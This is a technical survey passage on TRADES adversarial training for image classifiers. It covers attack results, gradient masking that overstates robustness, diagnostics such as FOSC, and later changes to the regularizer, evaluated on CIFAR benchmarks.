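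The TRADES paper also reports results for other attacks, several of which are weak tests of robustness. The network kept 81.24% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, 81.58% under L-BFGS and 81.55% under one version of DeepFool, all close to its natural accuracy of 84.92%. These attacks usually look for a perturbation with a small Euclidean length, so they make poor use of a budget that limits each pixel separately. The fast gradient sign method lowered accuracy further, to 61.06% in its plain version and 57.95% with momentum, but not as far as PGD did.

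Zhang and colleagues released the network they had tested and invited others to attack it. On the method's code page, Zhang, Yu and colleagues list the results:

| Attack on the released CIFAR-10 network (β = 6) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 56.61% |
| PGD-1,000 | 56.43% |
| FAB (June 2019) | 53.44% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |
| EWR-PGD (December 2020), the strongest listed | 52.92% |

The original figure was about 3.7 points too high. The flat curve between 20 and 1,000 steps had shown only that one kind of search had stopped improving. But the robustness was real, and a year and a half of public attacks reduced it only a little.

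The MNIST network is slightly more concerning. At a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 96.07% under 40 steps of PGD, practically the same as the 96.01% of standard adversarial training, and 95.60% under 1,000 steps. Square Attack reduced it to 92.58%, so gradient masking had probably inflated its accuracy under PGD by about three points.

The paper's transfer tests also favour TRADES, but they are harder to interpret than the main result. On images crafted against an undefended network, the TRADES network with $\beta=1$ reached 87.60% accuracy, compared with 84.39% for standard adversarial training. When each defended network was tested on images crafted against the other, TRADES reached 70.14% and standard adversarial training 66.00%. The two networks were tested on different images in this second test, so TRADES may have scored higher because it is a better defence, because its network produces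 stronger attacks, or both.

### The NeurIPS 2018 challenge

Outside evidence for TRADES came from the Adversarial Vision Challenge at NeurIPS 2018, a public competition on Tiny ImageNet. Defences returned only predicted labels, not scores or gradients. The five best entries from the untargeted attack track searched for the smallest change to each image that would fool the network, and a defence's score was the mean Euclidean length of that change. ResNets trained with TRADES came first among 1,995 submissions, 11.41% ahead of the runner-up. The same team also won the targeted attack track, using attacks transferred from a TRADES network.

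The result is credible evidence of robustness because other people built the attacks, and because masked gradients do little to stop an attacker who doesn't use gradients. It doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, since competitors chose their own networks and training. It also doesn't test the usual setting, in which the attacker knows the weights and has a fixed per-pixel budget.

### TRADES and adversarial logit pairing

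Engstrom and colleagues wrote ALP's objective as a label loss on clean inputs plus a weighted distance between clean and adversarial logits. In that form, it has the same structure as the TRADES loss.

| | ALP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss | Clean images, usually adversarial ones too | Clean images only |
| Pairing term | Squared distance between logits | KL divergence between probabilities |
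| What the training attack maximises | Label loss (on ImageNet, it aims at a chosen wrong class) | The pairing term itself |
| Theoretical support | None | A bound for two classes |

The most important difference between ALP and TRADES is probably the choice of attack. ALP finds its adversarial image by attacking the label loss, then measures the logit distance there, which may not be the largest within the budget. TRADES searches for the image that maximises the quantity it penalises. If the search succeeds, lowering the penalty limits how far the output can move.

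But a search that ignores the label can go the wrong way. Take the smooth one-pixel network from the discussion of ALP, whose correct logit leads by $2-\delta/2$ after a change of $\delta$. An attack on the label loss always moves to $\delta=8$, where the network is wrong. The KL divergence rises in both directions from the clean image, so if the initial noise is negative, PGD climbs to $\delta=-8$. There the network is more confident in the right answer than it was on the clean image, and the divergence is 0.35, compared with 1.52 at $\delta=8$. A real image has thousands of pixels, so this doesn't mean that half of all TRADES attacks fail, but some of the penalty may fall on changes that help the network.

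The KL divergence stays small when the logits change but the probabilities barely do. If the logits move from (10, 0, 0) to (14, 0, 0), the KL divergence is about 0.0003, while the ALP penalty is 16, so ALP heavily penalizes a harmless change that TRADES almost ignores.

On the code page, Zhang and colleagues stress that the pairing loss should be classification-calibrated, unlike ALP's squared distance. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the KL term has no such guarantee with ten classes either. Their paper contains no experiment with an ALP network, so it compares the two methods only conceptually.

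### Does fitting clean images break the min-max problem?

Fitting clean images is not enough to ruin a defence. TRADES computes its label loss on clean images alone, and the released network still classifies about 53% of images correctly under the strongest attacks. The objection that Engstrom and colleagues raised to the clean images in ALP's loss applies even more strongly to TRADES, because the main version of ALP kept adversarial images in the label loss.

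The no-pairing row in the CIFAR-10 table gives a rough estimate of the effect of adding clean images to the label loss. Robust accuracy fell by about one point relative to the standard network, from 47.04% to 45.89%. That is still far above the 0.6% that the released ALP network retained.

TRADES also remains a min-max problem. The clean cross-entropy doesn't depend on $x'$, so moving it inside the maximum changes nothing:

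$$\mathcal{L}(x,y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big].$$

In TRADES, the attacker and the defender still optimise the same function, though not the one that Mądry and colleagues chose. This isn't true of ALP, because its attack maximises one quantity and its weight update minimises another. That mismatch, the targeted attacks in training and the short evaluation are all more plausible explanations for ALP's failure than its use of clean images.

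There is a real weakness behind this objection, though. The label loss in TRADES uses no adversarial images, so all of the robustness has to come from the pairing term, which relies on a ten-step search for its maximum. If the network learns to make that search fail, nothing else in the loss will correct it, and this does happen in some TRADES runs.

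## When TRADES training overstates its own robustness

TRADES runs that differ only in their random seed can vary greatly in robustness. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the images and the noise that starts each attack. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some of these runs end with masked gradients while others do not. They trained ResNet-18 networks, mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A regular run and an unstable one on CIFAR-100 compare as follows.

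| Run | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.41% | 20.27% | 4.14 |
| Unstable | 28.72% | 10.42% | 18.30 |

Some gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack results is normal, since AutoAttack is the stronger test. But the unstable network scores 4.3 points higher than the other network under PGD-10 and is only about half as robust under AutoAttack.

This matters most when someone trains several networks and keeps the best. PGD-10 takes far less compute than AutoAttack, so PGD accuracy is a convenient way to choose among seeds. If one run has masked gradients, choosing this way will tend to favor that run. Choosing the best epoch within a run by PGD accuracy carries the same risk.

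Single-step adversarial training has a better-known sudden failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which a reasonably robust network quickly drops to 0% accuracy under PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020) recommends running PGD on a training batch and stopping when accuracy suddenly falls. That check doesn't work for an unstable TRADES run, because the network's PGD accuracy can go up.

### How often it happens

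Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

This criterion is demanding and probably misses milder cases of masking. On the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, accuracy was 8.35 points lower under a gradient attack than under a query-based one, so the gap on a similar network would have to shift by more than 16 points before the run counted as unstable. The table shows how many of ten runs, differing only in their seeds, met the criterion.

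| β | Setting | Unstable runs out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 10 |
| 3 | Learning rate 0.1, batches of 128 | 10 |
| 3 | Learning rate 0.1, batches of 256 | 7 |
| 3 | Learning rate 0.1, batches of 512 | 0 |
| 6 | | At most 1 |

Larger learning rates and more classes also made instability more likely. Small batches and large learning rates both make the weight updates noisier, which may be how a run enters a masked state. The seed matters most for settings in the middle of the table, such as $\beta=3$ with batches of 256, where a group that trained a single network could easily have seen either outcome and taken it for the normal one.

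### What the diagnostics measure

Li and colleagues used two diagnostics that look at the attack itself. One of them, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. For an attack that has reached $x'$ from the clean image $x$, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at $x'$. Then

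$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x')=\max_{\|u-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\langle u-x',\,g\rangle=\epsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x'-x,\,g\rangle.$$

This quantity is how much more the loss would rise if it kept its current slope and the attacker moved to the best point in the budget. It is never negative, and zero means the attack can gain nothing more by following the gradient.

If an attack on a two-pixel image with a budget of 8 ends with a gradient of 0.03 for the first pixel and −0.01 for the second, the best perturbation is +8 and −8. If the attack stopped there, FOSC is $8\times0.04-(0.24+0.08)=0$. If it stopped at +8 and +2, FOSC is $0.32-(0.24-0.02)=0.10$, because the second pixel could still move ten levels at a gain of 0.01 per level.

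Wang and colleagues tested FOSC on an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with standard adversarial training. They sorted PGD-10 examples into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1, and found that accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as FOSC decreased. A high FOSC therefore suggests that PGD stopped before converging.

The other diagnostic is step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS), which measures how closely the gradients at different steps of an attack align. Li and colleagues cite *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, by Lee, Bae and Yoon, for this metric. Cosine similarity is 1 for two gradients that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The gradient changes direction little between steps on a smooth loss surface, so the steps add up, but on a jagged surface it keeps turning and later steps may undo earlier ones. From these and other measurements,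 Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking causes the overestimation of robustness.

However, FOSC is also zero whenever the gradient is zero. The saturated network from the background section, with its logits multiplied by 100, would get a perfect score even though PGD cannot move. So would the bumpy one-pixel network if the dip where PGD gets stuck were rounded, because the slope at the bottom of a smooth dip is zero. *DAC-LoRA* (2025), which uses FOSC to control the strength of the attacks during fine-tuning, treats a lower score as a sign of a stronger adversarial example. That is reasonable on a network with informative gradients, but a low score doesn't show that the gradients are informative. FOSC is therefore more useful for detecting that an attack has gone wrong than for confirming that it worked.

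*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a related check, the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD produce. A small value means that the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts where the loss is high. But the check uses 10-step PGD to approximate the best attack, and PGD fails on an unstable TRADES network.

### Why TRADES can hide its own weak points

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the attack and the weight update using the same quantity. The attack raises the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions, and the update lowers it. The network can lower the divergence by becoming more robust or, as in logit pairing, by distorting the loss surface so that the ten-step attack stops at a harmless perturbation.

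This account is plausible but incomplete. In standard adversarial training, the attack also maximizes the same function that the update minimizes, the cross-entropy on perturbed images. If the pairing term alone were responsible, a larger $\beta$ should make masking more likely, because it puts more weight on a term that training can reduce by making the attack's search fail. The counts instead show less masking at larger $\beta$.

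One possible explanation is that with a small $\beta$, the label loss dominates and pushes the network toward confident predictions on clean images. Smoothing such a network over the whole perturbation budget would raise the label loss, whereas hiding the worst perturbations from the training attack might barely raise it. A large $\beta$ makes the network less confident, so hiding those perturbations has less benefit.

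The TRADES attack may also contribute because its initial noise is so small that every search starts almost at the clean image. A distortion in that small region could misdirect all of the searches. Attacks that start anywhere in the perturbation budget are less vulnerable to this. Both explanations are conjectures.

Training can progress smoothly even when the loss surface around each image is jagged, so an earlier result that seems to favor TRADES need not conflict with the FOSC and SGCS results. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that TRADES could fit images with completely random labels, while standard adversarial training could fail to converge. The paper attributes this to the gradients, which it found relatively stable for TRADES and unstable for the standard method. Those gradients update the weights, whereas FOSC and SGCS concern the gradients with respect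 to the pixels, which PGD follows. Smooth training may even make a jagged surface harder to notice, because the training loss looks normal.

### Runs that recover, and the proposed fix

In some unstable runs, the overestimation disappeared as training continued with the same settings. A run can therefore enter and leave masking, so whether the final network is masked depends partly on when training stops. Even if a run shows no sign of masking in its last epoch, saving the weights from the epoch with the highest PGD accuracy can yield a masked network.

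Recovery from catastrophic overfitting is a partial parallel. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), a few PGD-trained updates restored robustness to a network that had lost it during single-step training. To check that the network did not resist only PGD, the researchers attacked it in several ways immediately after the recovery. It kept 40.22% accuracy under PGD-10, 39.41% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, 41.05% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 38.68% under FAB. These figures are close, so the recovery seems real. However, all of these attacks use gradients, and a query-based attack would be a more informative test of a TRADES network.

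The self-healing runs gave Li and colleagues the idea for a fix. They compute FOSC during training and add Gaussian noise to the input images when the score exceeds a threshold. The noise is meant to push the network out of the masked state before it settles there. They also suggest changing the training settings to reduce instability, or retraining when a run is unstable.

The weak point of the fix is its threshold, which has no stated value. FOSC scales with the size of the gradient, so a cutoff chosen for one network may not suit another. FOSC also drifts upwards in healthy training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with standard adversarial training, it was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, and late in training fewer than 30% of the examples scored below 0.1. A sudden jump relative to the run's recent values is probably a better signal than any fixed threshold.

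Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing also relied on Gaussian noise, and both turned out to mask gradients. When noise appears to repair a TRADES network, the result should therefore be tested with AutoAttack rather than PGD.

### How far the finding reaches

All the networks in the study are ResNet-18s, trained by default at a constant learning rate, whereas most published recipes lower the rate toward the end. An appendix covers learning-rate decay, other datasets, a PGD inner attack and adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains the network against small changes to its weights. The exact counts therefore apply to one somewhat unusual recipe. The general pattern of more instability with small $\beta$, small batches and large learning rates is more likely to carry over, but whether it holds for the wide networks at the top of the robustness rankings is an open question.

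The usual $\beta=6$ is much safer than 1 or 3, but ten runs are too few to show that it is safe. If none of the ten is unstable, the true rate of instability could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and if one is, it could be as high as 39%. If the true rate were one in ten, a group training five networks would have a 41% chance of getting at least one unstable network. The setting is still widely used. *SORA* (2026), for example, uses $\beta=6$ for all its TRADES experiments and cites the original recommendation for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues released with this setting looks like a stable run, since its robust accuracy is only 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20.

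The results for smaller $\beta$ are more suspect, because Zhang and colleagues based their recommended range of 1 to 10 on a sweep that used only PGD-20, and Li and colleagues found PGD least reliable at the low end of that range. The sweep used CIFAR-10, where instability is less common, so its figures may well be right, but the accuracies for small $\beta$ should be checked with AutoAttack before being used to draw the trade-off curve.

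A network that easily passes the 8-point criterion can still have a milder form of masking, as the released MNIST network does. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) ran six 100-step gradient attacks, each with a different loss, on a small TRADES network, apparently the released MNIST one. The strongest left 93.62% accuracy, and AutoAttack left 92.71%. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial weight perturbation, the strongest gradient attack came within 0.05 points of AutoAttack, so weak attacks alone don't explain the 0.9-point gap on the TRADES network.

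The finding rests on one group's experiments, and no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated or disputed the counts. Anyone with a TRADES script could repeat the central comparison. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) says that reporting accuracy under a fixed-step PGD attack is still standard practice, and warns that the results are very sensitive to the attack's configuration. Gradient masking in TRADES runs could therefore go unnoticed in papers that test only with PGD.

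### What to check in practice

The useful check that takes the least compute is to run Square Attack alongside PGD on a sample of validation images, at intervals during training and again at the end. If accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under PGD, the gradients are probably masked, even if the gap is small. A sudden rise in PGD accuracy or in FOSC is a good reason to run the check early. Researchers should choose seeds and epochs by accuracy under Square Attack or AutoAttack, and a paper that reports TRADES as a baseline should give AutoAttack results for every seed.

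AutoAttack has a version of this check built in. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) describes a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. This threshold is far stricter than the 8-point criterion, so it may flag networks with only slight masking.

The warning was added after AutoAttack measured 18.50% accuracy for a defence reported at 52.4%, and Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one lowered that to 7.40%. So when the warning appears, the AutoAttack score may be too high, and it is worth running more restarts or an attack designed for the network. The unstable CIFAR-100 run's 10.42% may also be too high.

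A network can pass this check and still not be robust. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* tested a randomised defence that kept 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack and 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, so Square Attack was the weaker of the two, as it should be. But adversarial images transferred from other networks reduced its accuracy further than AutoAttack had. For a TRADES network with a small $\beta$ or an unusual recipe, a transfer attack from a regular run with another seed is an easy extra test, since the two networks differ little apart from the gradient masking.

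## Changes to the TRADES regularizer

Even a stable TRADES network loses natural accuracy, and most later changes to the pairing term are meant to recover some of it without reducing robustness.

### SCORE and the case against local invariance

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the loss to the definition of robust error. Let $t(x)$ be the true class probabilities of an image and $p(x)$ the network's. Standard adversarial training then amounts to minimising

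$$R_{\text{std}}=\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

where $x'$ ranges over the perturbation budget. This objective rewards a network for giving every nearby image the class probabilities of the original. Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.9 and a nearby, blurrier version is a cat with probability 0.7. A network that reports both numbers correctly pays a penalty of 0.116 on the second image. The true distribution is therefore not an optimal solution to its own robust learning problem, which Pang and colleagues call a paradox. They call the pressure toward constant predictions local invariance, and propose the self-consistent robust error (SCORE) instead:

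$$R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The target now changes with the image, so a network that matches the true probabilities everywhere has zero error. In the striped example from the TRADES theory, the Bayes classifier has a robust error of 1 but a SCORE of 0.

Nobody can minimise SCORE directly on photographs, because doing so requires the gradient of the true probabilities with respect to the pixels. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate that gradient with generative methods and got very noisy results. They turned to a bound instead. If a true distance $D$ replaces the KL divergence, the triangle inequality gives

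$$D\big(t(x'),p(x')\big)\le D\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)+D\big(t(x),p(x')\big).$$

Taking the worst $x'$ for each term and averaging over images gives $R_{\text{SCORE}}\le R_{\text{std}}+C$, where $C$ measures how much the true probabilities change within the budget and does not depend on training. The same inequality gives a lower bound, $|R_{\text{std}}-C|\le R_{\text{SCORE}}$, so pushing the standard objective far below $C$ must eventually make SCORE worse. In a one-dimensional toy problem with $C\approx0.12$, SCORE fell for about 100 training steps, then began to rise once the standard objective dropped below $C$. Pang and colleagues suggest that this explains robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines late in training, but they don't claim the explanation is conclusive.

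Plain distances train poorly in practice, so the loss they recommend uses the squared distance between probabilities, to which they extend the bound. Applied to TRADES, the pairing term becomes

$$\beta\max_{x'}\big\|p(x)-p(x')\big\|_2^2.$$

In the worked example this distance is $0.3^2+0.3^2=0.18$, close to the KL divergence of 0.208. The gradients differ much more when the network is confidently wrong on the perturbed copy. With perturbed probabilities of (0.001, 0.998, 0.001), the largest gradient on a perturbed logit is 0.80 for KL but about 0.005 for squared error. Pang and colleagues note that the logarithm in the KL divergence can concentrate the gradient on examples the network hasn't learned. Squared error gives such examples almost no gradient, which probably lets the network fit the others better.

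Pang et al. (2022) report that replacing KL divergence with squared error improves the results of leading training methods under AutoAttack, and that their networks ranked among the best on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks also trained on a million generated images, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

The improvement is weak evidence for the argument about invariance. Like the KL term, the squared pairing term is zero only when the network gives the same probabilities throughout the budget. The two terms differ in how much pressure they put on individual examples. The value of $C$ for photographs is also unknown. If a change of 8/255 almost never alters what a picture shows, $C$ is close to zero, and SCORE and the standard objective are nearly the same. The paper also proves that, for a true distance and $\beta\ge1$, the TRADES objective lies between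 $R_{\text{std}}$ and $(1+2\beta)R_{\text{std}}$. This links the two methods, but at $\beta=6$ the upper bound is 13 times the lower one.

### Splitting the KL gradient in two

Another approach keeps the KL divergence but reweights its parts. *RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) cites *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2024) for the result that a KL loss splits into a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy.

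Let $z$ and $z'$ be the clean and perturbed logits, $p$ and $q$ the corresponding probabilities, and $d_k=z_k-z'_k$. The split follows from the two gradients of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ given earlier.

1. The log-ratio $\ln(p_k/q_k)$ equals $d_k-c$, where $c$ is the same for every class. The divergence is therefore $\sum_j p_jd_j-c$.
2. The gradient on the clean logit of class $k$ was $p_k(\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}-\mathrm{KL})$. The constant cancels, leaving $\sum_j p_jp_k(d_k-d_j)$.
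3. A squared error has this same gradient if training treats the weights $p_jp_k$ and the perturbed logits as constants.
4. The gradient on the perturbed logit was $q_k-p_k$. This is the gradient of a cross-entropy whose labels are the clean probabilities, again treated as constants.

With bars marking the constants, the KL divergence has the same gradient as

$$\frac14\sum_{j,k}\bar p_j\bar p_k\Big[(z_k-\bar z'_k)-(z_j-\bar z'_j)\Big]^2\;-\;\sum_k\bar p_k\ln q_k.$$

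The values differ, since this sum is 1.182 in the worked example and the KL divergence is 0.208. Only the gradients matter for training.

The cross-entropy part moves the perturbed output toward the clean prediction, and the squared part moves the clean output toward the perturbed one. In the worked example, the squared part lowers the correct clean logit, outweighing the label loss about five to one at $\beta=6$, so it is a good candidate for the source of the lost natural accuracy.

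The squared part resembles the ALP penalty, but it compares gaps between logits, so adding a constant to every logit has no effect. It also weights each pair of classes by the product of their clean probabilities. In the worked example, the weight on classes 1 and 2 is 0.14. If the clean prediction were (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), that weight would be about 0.001, and the squared part would be close to zero.

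Once the parts are separate, a researcher can weight them independently. Dropping the squared part amounts to treating the clean output as a constant, and it leaves the label loss as the only term acting directly on the clean logits. This protects the clean prediction, because the regularizer moves the perturbed output toward the clean one but not the reverse. Applying the squared part to the perturbed logits as well corrects the perturbed prediction more strongly. In the worked example, it changes the gradient on the correct perturbed logit from −0.30 to −0.546. The derivation doesn't determine which change is better.

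### Helper examples and a guiding network

Changing the training targets is another way to protect natural accuracy. Helper-based training (HAT; Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) adds artificial helper examples to adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups HAT with methods that reduce the pressure on images near the decision boundary, on the view that full-strength attacks on these images hurt generalisation.

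In one CIFAR-100 comparison with ResNet-18, HAT has 59.19% natural accuracy and 23.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 55.39% and 24.51% for TRADES. HAT gains 3.8 points on clean images and loses 0.8 under attack. The comparison is only approximate, because the TRADES network was trained for it while the HAT figures come from earlier papers whose training settings may differ.

Learnable boundary guidance (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2021) takes the target from a second network. In its simplest form the robust network $f$ minimises

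$$\big\|f(x')-g(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $g$ is the guiding network and sees the clean image. The label doesn't appear in this term, and the robust network's own clean prediction is no longer the target for its perturbed one. This removes the conflict between the label loss and the pairing term over the clean output. The method's success then depends on $g$ supplying targets that a robust network can match.

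### Pairing two attacked copies

Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, don't pair the perturbed image with the clean one at all. They apply two random augmentations, such as crops and flips, to the same image, attack each version separately, and penalise the difference between the two attacked predictions:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(T_1(x)+\delta_1)\,\|\,p(T_2(x)+\delta_2)\big).$$

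JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two. Before comparing the predictions, the method divides the logits by 0.5 to sharpen them, because adversarially trained networks tend to make low-confidence predictions.

The reasoning is that an attack reveals which wrong class the network most easily confuses with the right one, and that class should not depend on how the image is cropped. Pairing two clean augmentations instead raised natural accuracy from 85.41% to 88.01% but lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 55.18% to 53.11%. This agrees with the TRADES paper's result for pairing with random noise.

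Wang and colleagues later used AutoAttack to compare TRADES with this method and their extension of it, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT). RAAT builds on an experiment with boundary images, which they define as images the network classifies correctly but gets wrong after an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on these images barely affected robustness and could improve natural accuracy, whereas weakening it on the remaining images badly reduced robustness.

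RAAT therefore trains boundary images on weak perturbations and all others on full ones, using cross-entropy with the label. It adds a pairing term for images that the network classifies correctly. With $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$ as two augmentations of an image and $s$ a random mixing weight between 0 and 1, the term is

$$\mathrm{JS}\big(p(s\dot x'+(1-s)\ddot x')\;\|\;s\,p(\dot x)+(1-s)\,p(\ddot x)\big).$$

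The network's prediction on a blend of two attacked images should match the same blend of its predictions on the two clean images. Wang and colleagues intend this to let the network's internal representation change with the perturbation, as long as the label stays the same.

The formulas don't quite match that intention. When $s=1$, the term compares $p(\dot x')$ with $p(\dot x)$, which is the TRADES pairing with a different divergence. The formal definition of robust alignment doesn't quite match it either. It requires each layer's output to change in proportion to the perturbation along the line from the clean image to the attacked one, but a network whose layer outputs don't change at all also satisfies this requirement.

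The table gives natural accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs. TRADES uses $\beta=6$.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.92 / 46.74% | 87.49 / 50.96% | 56.56 / 25.02% | 59.95 / 27.27% |
| TRADES | 79.67 / 47.62% | 85.35 / 51.88% | 55.39 / 24.51% | 59.51 / 27.71% |
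| Pairing of two attacked copies | 83.42 / 47.72% | 86.90 / 50.83% | 58.53 / 25.39% | 60.84 / 27.74% |
| RAAT | 83.69 / 47.94% | 87.54 / 51.76% | 58.53 / 25.65% | 59.89 / 27.81% |

RAAT improves on TRADES mostly in natural accuracy. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it gains 4.0 points on clean images but only 0.3 under AutoAttack, which is about the size of the spread between runs (0.17 for TRADES and 0.25 for RAAT). On the wider network it is slightly less robust than TRADES. The clearest robustness gain in the table is 1.1 points, on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. RAAT also uses adversarial images in its label loss, so the pairing term is not its only difference from TRADES.

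Wang and colleagues' baselines are somewhat weak. Liu and Ojha list 48.93% under AutoAttack for standard adversarial training with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which is higher than any ResNet-18 result for CIFAR-10 in Wang and colleagues' table. Their TRADES network on the wider architecture scores 51.88%, while the TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues released scores 53.08%, though it is also larger.

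Wang and colleagues ran a better test by building a version of RAAT on the code of ReBAT, a strong recent method that averages weights during training. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, RAAT raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65% and natural accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76%. This suggests that RAAT improves an already good training method, but the comparison does not include TRADES.

### RegMix: KL in both directions

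Liu and Ojha work on single-step training, which replaces the ten-step attack with a much shorter one. Their baseline, FGSM-PGK, penalises the squared difference between the outputs at the start and the end of the attack. They replace it with KL terms in both directions and add a term for the clean image. With the target distribution first, as in the rest of the notation here, the regularizer is

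$$a\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{start}}\|p_{\text{end}})+b\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{end}}\|p_{\text{start}})+c\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{clean}}\|p_{\text{end}}).$$

The paper prints each pair in the opposite order, but its text names the second distribution as the target. On this reading, the last term is the TRADES pairing term. The main weight is $a$, and $b$ and $c$ are roughly half as large. The three weights are 50, 20 and 20 on CIFAR-10, and 1,200, 700 and 700 on CIFAR-100. The large difference between the two datasets suggests that the weights need tuning for each dataset.

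With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the full loss reached 49.86% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.51% for FGSM-PGK, while clean accuracy fell from 81.58% to 80.08%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose by 0.56 points and clean accuracy fell by 2.7. The CIFAR-10 gain under PGD-10 was 1.38 points, so about three quarters of it disappeared under AutoAttack, the stronger test. With a wide network at twice the usual budget, AutoAttack accuracy was slightly below the baseline's, 34.59% against 34.81%, despite the paper's claim of better defence against stronger attacks.

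*RegMix* contains no TRADES network, so its results can't show whether the two-way regularizer improves on the one-way version. They show that a fast method can match the 48.93% achieved by ordinary multi-step training.

### Moving the KL term into the attack

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, leave KL out of the training loss and use it only to find adversarial images. They argue that many attacks are "pseudo-attacks", which raise the loss without changing the predicted class. Their first method, single point perturbation (SPP), searches for the image that maximises

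$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

then trains with cross-entropy on the clean and attacked images. In effect it is the mixed-batch baseline from the ALP paper with a different attack.

In the one-pixel example, the TRADES search can end at the harmless $\delta=-8$. The added cross-entropy addresses this weakness because it has a clear slope toward $\delta=8$ even at the clean image, so the combined attack moves in that direction.

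Their second method, structured confidence perturbation (SCP), uses the approximation $\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Among perturbations of a fixed Euclidean length, the approximation is largest along the leading eigenvector of $F$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $F$ is 3,072 by 3,072, but it can be written as $MM^\top$, where $M$ has one column per class. The 10 by 10 matrix $M^\top M$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues, and multiplying its leading eigenvector by $M$ gives the leading eigenvector of $F$. SCP then moves every pixel value by the full budget, in the direction given by the sign of the matching entry in that eigenvector.

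This step can choose the wrong sign for the perturbation. If $v$ is an eigenvector, so is $-v$, and the quadratic approximation has the same value for both. In the one-pixel example, one sign gives $\delta=8$, which fools the network, and the other gives $\delta=-8$, which doesn't. The published algorithm has no step that picks between them, so some of its training images may be easier to classify than the originals.

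ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 reached 80.72% natural accuracy and 64.93% under AutoAttack. SPP reached 81.90% and 70.15%, and SCP 82.69% and 70.47%. These are by far the largest gains among the recent changes, but Wei and colleagues trained with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value and ran AutoAttack with a limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The scores therefore can't be compared with the usual AutoAttack results at 8/255, which are near 50%, and the paper gives no AutoAttack result at that limit.

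The baselines for the Euclidean test also look weak. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 directly against Euclidean attacks of almost the same size. Their standard adversarial training reached 87.76% natural accuracy and 66.36% under AutoAttack, compared with 78.87% and 62.37% for Wei's group. SCP still beats the better baseline under attack. That would be remarkable for a network trained against a different kind of perturbation, so the result needs independent confirmation.

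### Where the changes agree and where they conflict

Most of this work attributes the weakness of plain TRADES to its pairing term, which pushes predictions to stay the same. In this account, the term has equal weight on every image, whether or not the extra stability prevents an error, and it distorts the clean prediction. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 support this diagnosis, since two different methods recovered about four points of natural accuracy at the same robustness. But in Wang and colleagues' comparison on Tiny ImageNet with the wide network, TRADES had the highest natural accuracy, 51.14% against 49.32% for RAAT, although RAAT was 1.3 points more robust.

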